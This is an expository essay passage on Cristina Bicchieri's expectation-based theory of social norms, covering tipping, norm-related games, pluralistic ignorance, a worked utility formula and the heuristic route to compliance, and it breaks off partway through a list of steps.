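# Social Norms as Expectations and Scripts: Why People Comply Without Deliberating, and What a Machine Would Need to Do the Same

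## What social norms are and what a theory of them must explain

Social norms are the unwritten rules of a group or society, such as returning a favour, waiting your turn and not staring at people you pass in the street. Legislatures do not pass them and courts do not enforce them. Someone who breaks one may face gossip, open criticism, ostracism or no penalty at all. Sociologists have studied social norms for more than a century. Economists and legal scholars came to them later, and philosophers have mostly asked what a norm consists of and why anyone would follow one.

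Tipping is an ordinary case. A driver stops at a diner on the motorway, eats, and leaves a few dollars for a waiter she has never met before and will probably never meet again. She has already had her meal, so the money cannot buy her better service, and nobody will come after her if she leaves without tipping. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), put forward one of the most influential theories of social norms, and she discusses the motorway tip in the book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*. One might suppose that the driver is obeying a private rule of conscience. Bicchieri replies that the same person may leave nothing in a foreign country, even where the bill does not include service, and a private rule ought to have travelled with her. (A private rule such as "tip where waiters live on tips" would not have, so the argument is suggestive and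 no more.)

Most people do not seem to think that diners tip less at a restaurant they don't expect to visit again. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) telephoned residents of Toronto and Vancouver and asked how much most people tip after a $10 meal. The average answer was $1.28 for a restaurant the customer visits often and $1.27 for one in a city the customer does not expect to visit again. These are guesses about other people's tips, so they are better evidence of what people expect of one another than of what anyone does.

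Actual tipping is less consistent. Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019), in *The Drivers of Social Preferences*, found that Uber passengers, who tip in private, tipped on a little over 15% of trips. Nearly 60% of passengers never tipped, and only 1% always did. The customary rate also changes over time. Debo and Snitkovsky (2025), in *A Modeling Framework for Tipping in the Presence of a Social Norm*, put it at 10% in American restaurants in the 1960s, 15% in the 1980s and 20% or more today. Diners are presumably not twice as grateful to waiters as they were in the 1960s, so what they do must depend partly on what other diners do.

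The example of the diner raises two separate questions. Why do people comply with a norm when they have to give something up to do so, and what happens in their minds when they comply?

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, list four possible motives: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as the fear of punishment, expectations about what other people do and approve of, and concern for those whom the act affects. They then built a task that removes fear of punishment and concern for others. Participants worked alone and anonymously, moving a circle across a screen and past a traffic light while their money decreased every second. The rule, given in the instructions, was to wait for green. Waiting cost about half the money, and jumping the light harmed nobody and brought no penalty, yet between 55% and 70% of people waited. That leaves respect for rules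 and expectations about others as explanations, and much of the disagreement among theorists of norms is over how much each contributes.

A separate question is what goes on in the driver's mind. She might weigh the cost of the tip against the waiter's disappointment and her own embarrassment, and then decide. Or she might put the money down without thinking, because that is what people do at the end of a meal. Bicchieri calls conscious weighing the deliberational route to a decision. On what she calls the heuristic route, features of the situation call up a default rule from memory, often as part of a script, a stored outline of how an event of that kind usually goes.

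Whether people deliberate about following a rule is a separate question from whether their compliance depends on what they expect others to do. A man who tells the truth without ever thinking about it might well stop if he discovered that everyone around him lied systematically. In that case, his honesty had always depended on an expectation he had never considered. Someone else may agonise over a rule and then follow it purely for its own sake.

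### Social norms and other kinds of rule

A useful test is to ask what would have to change before a person stopped complying.

A **law** is written down and backed by formal penalties, often with officials involved. Bicchieri imagines a country where the law forbids bribing public officers and many citizens privately condemn bribery, yet bribes are common and people tolerate them. The written law there would be a poor guide to how people behave when dealing with officials.

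Commitment to a **moral rule** is not supposed to depend on what other people do. Most of us would refuse to kill someone we deeply dislike even if killing became common and went unpunished. Bicchieri admits that this is an idealisation, and in a footnote she cites recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers as evidence of how far even this commitment can erode when murder becomes routine. In her view, a person's attitude to a rule makes it moral, whatever its content.

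A **habit** also persists when other people change what they do, so it is not a norm even if millions of people share it. People brush their teeth in the morning because they like clean teeth, and they would carry on if their neighbours stopped.

A **descriptive norm** is a pattern that people follow because they see others following it, with no sense of obligation. Bicchieri's example is the miniskirt of the 1960s. Most women would not have worn one unless they thought it was in fashion, but a woman who kept wearing long skirts wronged nobody. The dependence can be one-sided, since followers copy the trendsetter but she need not care whether they do.

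A **convention** solves a coordination problem, so following it is in each person's interest as long as the others follow it too. Traders on a stock exchange floor, for example, signal with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who invents her own signals loses the sale, but the loss is hers alone, so nobody else has reason to complain.

A **social norm** differs from a convention in that people are still tempted to break it when everyone else complies. The driver would still save a few dollars by not tipping, however many other customers tip. If Bicchieri is right, a social norm also differs from a moral rule, because the driver would no longer be willing to tip if she came to believe that nobody tipped or that nobody thought she should.

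Fashions, conventions, social norms and moral principles overlap. "Dress-down Friday" in an office is a fashion, while a Los Angeles gang's dress code is a social norm, and breaking it brings punishment. A convention becomes a social norm when breaking it hurts other people. Everyone has a selfish reason to drive on the usual side of the road, but people also blame a driver who doesn't, because he endangers them. So two customers who leave identical tips may be following different kinds of rule, one a social norm and the other a moral principle about fair pay.

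### Three games

Researchers who want to study norms under control use simple games, usually with real money as the payoff. Three of them come up constantly.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Bicchieri's version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

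In the *dictator game*, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. A player who cared only about money would keep everything, but Gächter and colleagues cite a figure showing that people give away about 28% on average.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, so the proposer should offer next to nothing. But many proposers offer half, and Kahneman and colleagues found that most participants would rather forgo $2 than accept an unfair split of $10.

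A generous offer in the ultimatum game may only be prudent, since the other player can retaliate. In the dictator game the other player can't, which makes it a fair model of the tip at the diner. Debo and Snitkovsky adopt an analogy in which the customer is the dictator and divides whatever value she got from the service beyond its price. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly conflict but everyone can gain from cooperation. Bicchieri holds that social norms exist for such situations.

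None of the games reveals a player's motive by itself. Someone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma may be kind or may be following a norm of cooperation. Bicchieri proposes a way to tell which in *The Rules We Live By*. The experimenter first finds people who cooperate whenever they expect the other player to, then gives them a game in which the other player must do the opposite of whatever they do, so they can only cheat or be cheated. A benevolent person should prefer to be cheated if the loss is modest. Someone who cooperates because a norm requires it, and has no special goodwill towards the stranger, has no reason to accept the loss.

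### Where the expectation-based theory came from

The idea that norms rest on expectations is older than Bicchieri's book. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling treated norms as clusters of self-fulfilling expectations. People expect others to behave in a certain way, adjust their own behaviour to fit, and so confirm the expectation.

The philosopher David Lewis formalised part of this idea in 1969. He defined a convention as a regular pattern of behaviour that is an equilibrium of a coordination game, meaning that each person's action is the best reply to everyone else's. He also required that at least one other pattern would have worked, which makes conventions arbitrary. For example, a country can drive on the left or on the right. People usually settle on one pattern by following precedent. Once they have, the expectation that others will conform gives each person sufficient reason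 to conform.

That reasoning fails in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player is confident that the other will cooperate, she can get 4 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, so her confidence makes defecting more attractive. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, another philosopher, argued in 1977 that norms arise to solve problems of this kind, and that sanctions make them work. But punishing offenders leaves the punisher worse off, so each bystander would prefer to leave it to somebody else. A norm that requires people to punish would also have to be enforced. Sanctions also don't explain the case of the motorway diner.

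The economist Robert Sugden suggested that people have a natural aversion to acting against what others want and expect of them. Bicchieri objects that this aversion is strong among family and friends, who have little need of norms, and weak among strangers, who need them most. She proposes that people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they expect others to follow it, which is the belief Lewis relied on, and also believe that others think they ought to follow it. Some comply because they fear punishment, and others because they accept that what people expect of them is reasonable. She thinks a norm can survive among anonymous strangers only if enough people comply for the second reason.

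The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), co-written by Bicchieri, is where readers often meet this history. It groups three rival families of theory as "early theories". The sociologist Talcott Parsons held that people absorb norms in childhood until they want to comply. The second family holds that people conform in order to be good members of their group, and the third that they weigh the punishment they would face for not conforming. The label makes these theories sound more discredited than they are. Gächter and colleagues (2025) still attribute a good part of rule-following to unconditional respect for rules, which is close to Parsons's view.

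Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood offered a more recent rival account in 2013. They argued that norms function to make people accountable to one another, and that this accountability separates a norm from a mere shared practice. The encyclopedia entry groups them with theorists who explain norms by their useful functions, and objects that many norms are useless or harmful. That objection has force against an explanation of why norms arise, but much less against a claim about what a norm is, because people can hold each other to account over a harmful rule as easily as over a good one.

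### Why neither behaviour nor belief is enough

A social norm is more than whatever people regularly do, since people regularly brush their teeth without this being a social norm. Defining norms by regular behaviour also makes prohibitions hard to identify. When a rule against staring at strangers works, there is no staring to observe, but people might also not stare because they are not interested. The political scientist Robert Axelrod added punishment to the definition, so that a norm exists where people usually act in a certain way and are punished when they do not. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, players have only two moves, so defection has to serve as both the offence and the punishment, and an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell which is which.

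A norm can shape conduct even when nobody does what it requires. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and put them in his debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid having to share the catch. This secrecy makes sense only if they recognised a duty to reciprocate and to share. One ethnographer's report is weak evidence for general claims about the Ik, but the argument requires only one possible case.

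Defining norms by beliefs alone does no better, because people's beliefs about what is right often fail to predict what they do. The sociologist Richard LaPiere reported in 1934 that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, while the behaviour he witnessed was tolerant. A person's view of what ought to be done (her personal normative belief) can also differ from her view of what others think ought to be done (a normative expectation). When a researcher asked landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s whether they would let a flat to an unmarried couple, all of them said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1969 study of racial discrimination by Warner and DeFleur in which beliefs about what society demands affected behaviour more than personal convictions did.

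People can hold the right belief about a norm and still not act on it. A traveller may tip at home but not abroad without having changed her mind about tipping. Bicchieri notes the same inconsistency in more serious matters, such as returning favours and dividing things fairly, among people who approve of the norm and have followed it before. Sometimes the cause is temptation, or a change in sanctions or expectations. Where none of these has changed, Bicchieri considers whether anything in the situation brought the norm to mind.

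## Norms as conditional preferences resting on expectations

Neither conduct nor approval reliably shows which norms a group has, so Bicchieri asks what people would prefer to do if they held certain beliefs about one another. She published a first version of her definition of a norm in 1993 and a much fuller one in 2006, in *The Rules We Live By*.

### The definition

The definition needs a rule of behaviour (for example, "leave a tip after a meal"), a population, and a type of situation that a mixed-motive game can represent. The rule is a social norm in that population if enough people satisfy both of these conditions:

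1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow the rule in such situations, provided they believe that
   - enough other people follow it, and
   - enough other people expect them to follow it.

Some people comply only if they also believe that others want them to comply and may reward or punish them.

Bicchieri calls knowledge of the rule the contingency condition. An empirical expectation is a belief about what others do, and a normative expectation is a belief about what others think one ought to do. A conditional preference is a preference that depends on these beliefs. A rule can count as a norm even if nobody holds the beliefs, as long as people would want to comply if they did.

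Knowing a rule includes knowing when it doesn't apply. A duty to avenge a relative usually lapses if the death was an accident, and a duty to return gifts may not cover a gift that was really a bribe. The driver who tips at home but not abroad may just be unsure whether the rule covers foreign restaurants. People also exploit these limits by avoiding situations where a norm would bind them or by arguing that the present situation is of a different kind.

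People usually form empirical expectations by watching what others do over a long time. When conduct is private, they have to judge it by its visible results. In a community that forbids sex before marriage, low numbers of teenage pregnancies suggest that people are obeying the norm, although careful contraception would have the same result. Bicchieri suspects that this is why norms about private conduct outlast others, and that they may collapse quickly once people learn how many have been breaking them.

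Normative expectations are harder to define, because "expect" can mean either "predict" or "require". Neighbours who have always seen a man return favours will predict that he will return the next one, and they may also think that he owes it. The 2006 chapter uses both meanings, though it mostly intends obligation. Bicchieri also separates obligation from prudent advice, and counts only beliefs about obligation as normative expectations. When people think a driver ought to keep to the right because she might otherwise get killed, the "ought" is prudential. When they think someone dividing a cake ought to cut equal slices because that is fair to the others, it is an obligation.

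Guala (2017), in *Review of Cristina Bicchieri’s Norms in the wild*, points out that Bicchieri's 1993 definition mentioned only what people prefer and what they believe others do, so it explained norms in non-normative terms. The later versions rely on beliefs about what people ought to do and leave the "ought" unexplained. Guala doesn't think this makes the definition circular, since it explains a norm of the group by the beliefs of individuals. He suggests that Bicchieri could explain the "ought" by saying that normative expectations consist of dispositions to praise, reproach, punish or take offence. Her view would then be close to that of Brennan and his co-authors, who hold that norms make people accountable to one another.

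The conditional preference is a separate condition because expectations alone don't produce compliance. Someone with the knife may believe that everyone else cuts equal slices and that they all think she should too, and still cut herself a bigger one. If she doesn't, she must prefer to comply. That preference is conditional only if losing either expectation would make her stop wanting to comply. In the Hear This Idea interview *Cristina Bicchieri on Social Norms and the Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri says that most people are conditional in this way, and that those who ignore expectations altogether, the "angels and the devils", are in the small tails of the distribution. If she were wrong about the proportions, the definition would still hold, but fewer rules would count as social norms.

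A person can prefer something in this sense without liking it. In *Why Do People Do What They Do?*, a training manual for UNICEF, Bicchieri (2015) compares the norm-follower to a ship's captain who throws valuable cargo overboard to save the ship. All things considered, the captain prefers to lose the cargo, even though she may hate doing it. A teenager who joins a crowd in teasing his friend may be in the same position.

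Guala also objects that it's odd to make a preference depend on one's own beliefs. If John wants to queue only if Jane queues, he cares about what Jane does, and his belief about her matters only when he decides how to act. This is a fair correction, but it requires only a small change to the theory. We can say that John prefers to queue if Jane does, and acts on his best guess about what she will do.

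The more serious objection is that, fear of punishment aside, it is unclear why anyone would do something merely because other people think she ought to. Bicchieri's answer is that people often accept such expectations as legitimate. She imagines a man who has been lied to so often that he no longer expects honesty from anyone. If others still demand honesty from him, he will probably find the demand unreasonable and feel no guilt about lying. She argues that people feel guilty only if they already accept that others are entitled to what they expect, so guilt can't be the basic reason for complying. To explain why people accept some expectations and not others, she mentions that they see what a norm does for their society and tend to value long-standing practices. Guala adds that evolution may have favoured people who meet expectations, because nobody can cooperate with an unpredictable partner.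 Neither explanation is worked out in detail, and the definition is better at stating when people will comply than at explaining why they care.

### Norms that exist without being followed

Bicchieri distinguishes between *conditional followers*, who know the rule and would comply given the right expectations, and *followers*, who also have those expectations and therefore want to comply. A rule is a social norm if it has enough conditional followers. Whether people follow it depends on how many of those conditional followers are also followers.

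Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in an office would wash their own cups if they thought that most of the others did and that most of the others thought they should. Washing up is then a social norm in that office. If all 80 come to believe that hardly anyone washes up, they stop, but the norm still exists because they remain conditional followers, people who would comply if they held both beliefs. A convention, in Bicchieri's scheme, exists only if it is followed. The 1993 definition of a social norm would also have excluded this case, since it required almost everyone to believe that almost everyone else complied.

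Bicchieri doesn't say how many people must be conditional followers for a norm to exist. She expects everyone in a small group to be a conditional follower of its norms, and nearly everyone in a population where a norm is well established, but perhaps far fewer where the norm is new or people don't think it important. Individuals also differ in how much compliance they need to see. One person in the office may wash up if a quarter of the others do, and another only if three quarters do, so offices with equally many conditional followers can end up with very different levels of compliance. Leaving the number vague is realistic, but it means that two researchers could agree about the beliefs and preferences of every person in the office and still disagree about whether it has a norm.

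The Ik, who mended their roofs at night to avoid owing favours, differ from the office workers because they still seem to have expected favours to be repaid. A man and his neighbour both knew that if the neighbour helped with the roof, the man would owe him a favour, so the man avoided the situation in which the rule applied. He might even have been a follower in Bicchieri's technical sense, someone who would have wanted to repay the favour if he had accepted one.

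All this rests on Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, which needs to be read with care. He lived among them in the 1960s, during a severe famine, and concluded that their culture had made them selfish. Later researchers found the Ik routinely sharing food and shelter, and attributed what Turnbull saw to starvation. If they are right, the case fits Bicchieri's argument well, because the Ik may have still recognised a duty to share during the years when they tried hard to avoid it.

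### Norms that most people dislike

*The Great Illusion* (2015) lists the Ik's rules of reciprocity among the norms that everybody dislikes and tries to get around, along with norms of revenge and the bribery of officials. It may seem puzzling that such norms last, because if nearly everyone wanted a rule gone, they could presumably just stop following it.

Bicchieri's example is a community in which many Muslim women dislike wearing the veil and do not think their religion requires it. Each of them wears it because she believes the others think she should. The others see her veil but not her opinion of it, so they take it as a sign of religious conviction and become more certain that she would disapprove if they went without. Each woman may therefore think she is unusual in disliking the veil.

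Social psychologists call this **pluralistic ignorance**. People believe that their private views differ from everyone else's when they don't, and their public behaviour hides the mistake. In a milder case that Bicchieri gives her own students, a lecture is hard to follow, nobody raises a hand, and each student concludes that the others must have understood. She also cites a survey of drinking at Princeton, in which most students wanted to drink less than they did, but each thought that the others enjoyed it.

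The women's empirical expectation is true, since the others do wear the veil, but their normative expectation is false. Both expectations still support the women's preference to wear it, because a preference can depend on a false belief as easily as on a true one. A review of *Norms in the Wild* (2016) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the same point about consensus, that a norm needs people to expect agreement about what one ought to do, even if they don't actually agree.

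Bicchieri and Brennan's group disagree here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brennan and his co-authors say that a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members personally hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. If nearly everyone secretly rejects the veil, few people hold the attitude, so nobody can know that many do. On the most natural reading of their definition, then, the group has no norm, only a shared mistaken belief that it has one. Bicchieri's definition seems more useful for predicting what the women will wear, while the definition from Brennan's group fits the idea that a group's norms should have something to do with what its members value.

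A bad norm could also survive without any ignorance. Once everyone complies, complying may be each person's best response, even if they know that the others dislike the norm too. *'Everybody's doing it'* (2020) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations by examining how information about other people's preferences affects the survival of a bad norm. The results clearly supported pluralistic ignorance. However, an experimental norm has no family honour or religious authority behind it, and Bicchieri accepts that fear can be enough to keep a bad norm in place. In her view, freedom from a bad norm is a public good, and whoever speaks up first may suffer badly for providing it.

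Whether information helps may also depend on the society. In *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026) built a mathematical model of how such misperceptions form and change in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms, and "loose" cultures, which have flexible ones. They use it to explain why people often underestimate support for climate action and women's rights, and why some societies change faster than others. The remedies they discuss for loose cultures include sharing accurate information.

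### How a norm changes the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, expecting the other player to cooperate gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate. Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes what the players prefer, so that those who follow the norm are in effect playing a different game.

A player who follows the norm and has the right expectations most prefers that both players cooperate. Her second choice is that both defect, her third is that she defects while the other cooperates, and her last is that she cooperates while the other defects. If the other player has the same preferences, each wants to do whatever the other does. They are then in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both cooperate, which both players prefer, and one in which both defect.

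A social norm makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. It differs from a convention because a convention solves a coordination problem that already exists, such as drivers' need to agree on a side of the road. Players in a prisoner's dilemma have a coordination problem only because of the norm, and only if they care about it.

Game theorists sometimes let payoffs stand for everything a player cares about. On that reading, two norm-followers were never in a prisoner's dilemma, so the norm had no dilemma to transform. Bicchieri's claim that norms transform the game makes sense if the original payoffs are sums of money and the new ones describe what the players want given the norm.

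A norm-follower seldom knows whether the other player is one too. Bicchieri treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines the other player's type. With some probability he is a norm-follower who sees a coordination game, and otherwise he sees an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and will defect. The norm-follower cooperates if she thinks it likely enough that he is also one. If he then defects, she lowers her estimate of that probability and may defect from then on. This would fit the rapid decline in cooperation that experimenters see when some players start to cheat.

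### The utility function

An appendix to the chapter gives this idea a formula and works through an example. The payoffs in the example are as follows, with Self's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Self defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The appendix treats a norm as a function that goes from what the other players do to what one ought to do. Here the norm tells each player to cooperate if the other cooperates. It gives no instruction to someone whose partner defects, so nobody breaks it when both defect. A player's utility is then:

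*utility = own material payoff − k × the largest loss that a breach imposes on anyone other than the violator*

The loss is what the victim would have received if the violator had complied, minus what she actually receives. If nobody is worse off, the loss is zero. The player's sensitivity to the norm is *k*, which is zero or more. A player whose *k* is zero cares only about the material payoff.

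Suppose Self defects while Other cooperates. Other gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2, so Self's utility drops from 4 to 4 − 2*k*. Other's utility also drops, from 0 to −2*k*, using his own *k*. Bicchieri deducts from Other's utility too because someone who cares about a norm dislikes suffering a breach as well as committing one.

Self now prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 2 is greater than 4 − 2*k*, that is, if her *k* is greater than 1. The same goes for Other, so mutual cooperation is a strict equilibrium when both have a *k* above 1. More generally, *k* has to exceed the violator's gain divided by the victim's loss, both of which are 2 in this example. If mutual cooperation paid 3 each, as it does in the main text of the chapter, the violator would gain only 1 and the victim would lose 3, so any *k* above 1/3 would be enough. People should therefore find it easier to follow a norm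 when breaking it gains them little and hurts someone else a lot.

If both players have a *k* of 2, the table becomes:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Self cooperates | 2, 2 | −4, 0 |
| Self defects | 0, −4 | 1, 1 |

This is the coordination game. Cooperation is worth 2 if the other player cooperates too, and it leads to a very bad result if he doesn't. How sure does Self have to be? Let *p* be the probability that Other cooperates. Then her expected utilities are:

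- from cooperating: 2*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 4
- from defecting: 0*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 − *p*

Cooperating is better if 6*p* − 4 > 1 − *p*. That simplifies to 7*p* > 5, so *p* must be greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

The book mistakenly states that 1/2 is enough. At a probability of 60%, cooperating is worth −0.4 and defecting is worth 0.4, so Self should defect. One half is the correct figure for the stag hunt, another game in the same chapter. In that game, two hunters get 2 each if they hunt a stag together, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 for certain, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing.

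For any *k*, the calculation is:

- cooperating is better if 2*p* − 2*k*(1 − *p*) > (4 − 2*k*)*p* + (1 − *p*)
- collecting terms gives (4*k* − 1)*p* > 2*k* + 1
- so, for *k* above 1, *p* must be greater than (2*k* + 1)/(4*k* − 1)

At a *k* of 1, the threshold is 100%, so even a player who is completely certain is no better off cooperating. The threshold falls to 94% at a *k* of 1.1, 71% at 2, 58% at 5 and 54% at 10. It approaches 50% as *k* grows but never reaches it.

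A player who cares enormously about a norm still needs better than even odds that the other player will cooperate before she follows it, because *k* also measures how much she minds being cheated. When *k* is very large, the money hardly matters and she just wants to avoid a breach by either player. A breach occurs when one player cooperates and the other defects, so she cooperates only if she thinks he is more likely to cooperate than to defect. If *k* covered only her own breaches, the threshold would be 1/(2*k* − 1), which is 1/3 for a *k* of 2 and falls towards zero as *k* grows. The formula assumes that norm-followers mind being cheated as much as they mind cheating, but whether they do is an empirical question.

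The slip changes what the theory predicts, though not the definition. If 60% of a population have a *k* of 2 and the rest care only about money, the book's figure implies that the norm-followers should cooperate with a stranger, but its formula implies that they should not. The norm would then go unfollowed even though most people are ready to follow it. The norm-followers need to be more than 71% sure that a stranger will cooperate. This is more demanding than being 71% sure that he cares about the norm, because a stranger who cares may still doubt them and defect.

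The formula deducts nothing for a breach that reduces nobody's payoff, so it predicts that everyone will jump the light in the task that Gächter and his colleagues devised, but most people waited. A woman who goes without a veil takes no money from anybody either, so the formula doesn't cover one of the chapter's main examples unless offence counts as a material loss.

The formula also takes the norm as given. Someone dividing $10 with a partner who did most of the work needs to know whether the norm is equal shares or shares in proportion to effort. The formula applies only once that is settled, and it doesn't explain how the norm arose.

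### Whose expectations count

The 2006 definition refers to a population, which may be a handful of people or a whole nation. People don't care equally about the opinions of everyone in a nation, so in *Norms in the Wild* (2016) Bicchieri replaces the population with a **reference network**, the people whose actions and opinions matter to someone making a particular decision. A social norm is then a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most of their reference network follows it and thinks they should too.

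Bicchieri's training manual gives the example of a father deciding how to discipline his children. He may care a great deal about how other parents in his community do it and how they think he should do it. He probably cares much less about what the children think, or about parents on the other side of the world. The people whose behavior and opinions matter can also change with the decision. For example, someone choosing clothes for a special event may look only to people of her own gender.

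Some members of a person's network have more influence than others on whether that person follows a norm. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the norm against breastfeeding from birth in some traditional households depends especially on what the mother-in-law would say. Telling a young mother that most women in the country approve of early breastfeeding would presumably do little good if she is worried about her mother-in-law's reaction. For child marriage, the people to reach may be the villagers who decide whom young people marry.

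This makes the theory more realistic, but the wording of the definition doesn't quite fit the change. It refers to what "most people" in the network do and think, which suggests a head count, while the mother-in-law example suggests that one person can outweigh the rest. It's also unclear who belongs to the network of the driver at the motorway diner, because she knows nobody there. Perhaps her network is something like "people who eat in restaurants", but that is close to the anonymous population that the new term replaced.

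### Later models

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2020) compares the 2006 formula with other ways of putting norms into a utility function. The simplest is to give people a fixed dislike of unequal payoffs. This explains much of the sharing observed in experiments, but it can't explain why someone would be nice to others only if she believes they will be nice to her. More elaborate models let a player's kindness depend on the kindness she expects, but the theorist decides in advance what counts as kind and assumes that every player agrees. Bicchieri and Sontuoso object that ideas of fairness vary between groups and situations, so a model should include people's beliefs about what others consider appropriate.

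They had proposed a model of this sort in 2015. Its players know several possible rules, such as equality, efficiency and reciprocity, but are unsure which applies. Each player has a *norm-conjecture*, a set of probabilities for the actions that might be appropriate. She uses it to work out what the other players probably expect to receive, and her utility falls if they receive less than that.

Suppose a woman dividing $10 thinks it equally likely that the appropriate share for her partner is $5 or $2. She estimates that he expects $3.50, the average of the two. If she gives him $2, he gets $1.50 less than that, and *k* determines how much the shortfall bothers her. If she gives him $5, there is no shortfall. The model also takes her empirical expectations into account. If she doesn't believe that all the other players will follow some rule, she cares only about her own payoff.

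Unlike the 2006 formula, the 2015 model allows players to be unsure which rule applies. It also adds up the losses of everyone affected instead of counting only the largest, so dumping rubbish on a hundred neighbours counts as worse than dumping it on one. But it still doesn't explain where the list of possible rules comes from, and a breach still matters only if it lowers someone's payoff.

Other economists link norms to social identity. In a 2010 model by Benjamin and colleagues, a person privately prefers one action and belongs to a social category that prescribes another. She chooses a weighted average of the two, and the weight on the prescription grows with her attachment to the category. If she would privately give $2, her category prescribes $5, and the prescription has a weight of one third, she gives $3. The model can explain why reminding people of an identity changes what they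 do, but it leaves out their expectations about other people, which Bicchieri considers essential.

Bénabou and Tirole proposed in 2006 that people contribute to public goods partly to look public-spirited. Their model includes what observers infer about a person from her actions, but it assumes that everyone already regards generosity as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is still no general model that combines empirical and normative expectations and applies to every game.

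### A rational reconstruction

Bicchieri says repeatedly that her definition is a "rational reconstruction" of what a social norm is, meaning that it replaces a vague everyday idea with a precise one. She does not offer it as a description of the beliefs people really have or of how they deliberate, if they deliberate at all. Few diners, for example, estimate the probability that other customers tip, and nobody at a cash desk multiplies a stranger's loss by *k*.

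Bicchieri accepts that her reconstruction of social norms must yield testable predictions, which keeps the theory open to evidence. If people's expectations changed, their behaviour should change in the way the definition implies, and experimenters can try to bring about such changes. Someone who kept complying after she had stopped believing that others complied, or that they thought she should, would not be following a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. If nearly everyone turned out to be like that, the definition would still be clear but would apply to very little.

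Bicchieri can also allow for people who comply automatically, such as the man who tells the truth without thinking about it, because she treats beliefs and preferences as dispositions. She borrows David Lewis's remark that a habit is under rational control if the person would drop it as soon as they believed it no longer served their desires. She thinks the same holds for following a norm.

Guala is not convinced that this is enough. He accepts that expectations matter when someone breaks a norm or when people begin to question it. But he thinks they play only a minor part in ordinary cases, where compliance probably comes entirely from the automatic response to the situation.

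## Norms as scripts set off by cues

Bicchieri agrees with Guala that people usually comply with norms automatically, but she draws a different conclusion about expectations. In *Habits of the Mind*, the second chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, she argues that people who recognise a familiar situation recall a rule together with the expectations that support it. These expectations can then affect behaviour even if people never think about them.

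### Two routes to a decision

If the driver at the motorway diner took the ideal deliberational route, she would list her options (leave nothing, leave 10%, leave 20%), estimate how likely each was to lead to an angry waiter or a pang of guilt, and choose the one with the highest expected utility. *The Rules We Live By* treats this as an ideal that people often fall short of. A person who consciously weighs the costs and benefits as she sees them is still deliberating, even if she does it badly. On the heuristic route, the driver would skip this weighing and follow a default rule.

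Bicchieri expects people to deliberate when they will have to answer for a choice, when it has serious or lasting consequences, or when they have the time and inclination. Temptation can also make them deliberate. Someone who owes her neighbour a few favours may wonder whether to repay them when she is about to move to another town.

People may also start deliberating when they notice someone breaking a norm. In a *public goods game*, each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns more by holding back. When people play several rounds, many contribute at first and stop once they see others holding back. Bicchieri suggests that they begin by following a norm of cooperation by default and become aware of it only when somebody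 breaks it. They might also just be learning that they earn more by keeping their money.

The rest of the time, people follow the default rule. The driver probably gives no thought to the tip after an ordinary lunch, but she may if she is short of money or her boss is at the table. People also mix the two routes. The driver may take the tip for granted and then spend a minute deciding whether to leave 18% or 20%.

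Bicchieri thinks deliberation often makes people less likely to comply with a norm, especially when they are anonymous and nobody can punish them. If so, a driver who thinks about whether to tip the waiter should be more likely to keep her money. But Bicchieri also allows that she might instead conclude that the waiter has a fair claim to it.

Asking people how they reached a decision doesn't reliably show which route they took. In experiments by Latané and Darley in 1968, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but they didn't realise that the bystanders had affected them. People who only heard a description of the experiments also thought that bystanders would make no difference. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on the same common-sense theory of what causes behaviour. If the driver says she tips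 because waiters are badly paid, she may be right, but her answer doesn't show that she thought of this at the time.

### From the context to the norm

Bicchieri sets out the heuristic route as a sequence that starts with a context and ends with an active norm. At the diner, it might go like this:

1. **Context.** The driver walks into a building beside the motorway. It has countless features, from the colour of the floor to the number of windows.
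2. **Attention to cues.** She notices only a few of them. Because she is hungry, the menus and the plates of food stand out. Other things would catch her eye whatever she wanted, such as a threatening customer or a uniform.
3. **Interpretation.** She takes the man with the notepad for a waiter and assumes he is coming over to take her order.
4. **Categorisation.** She compares the place with others she remembers and classes it as a restaurant with table service.
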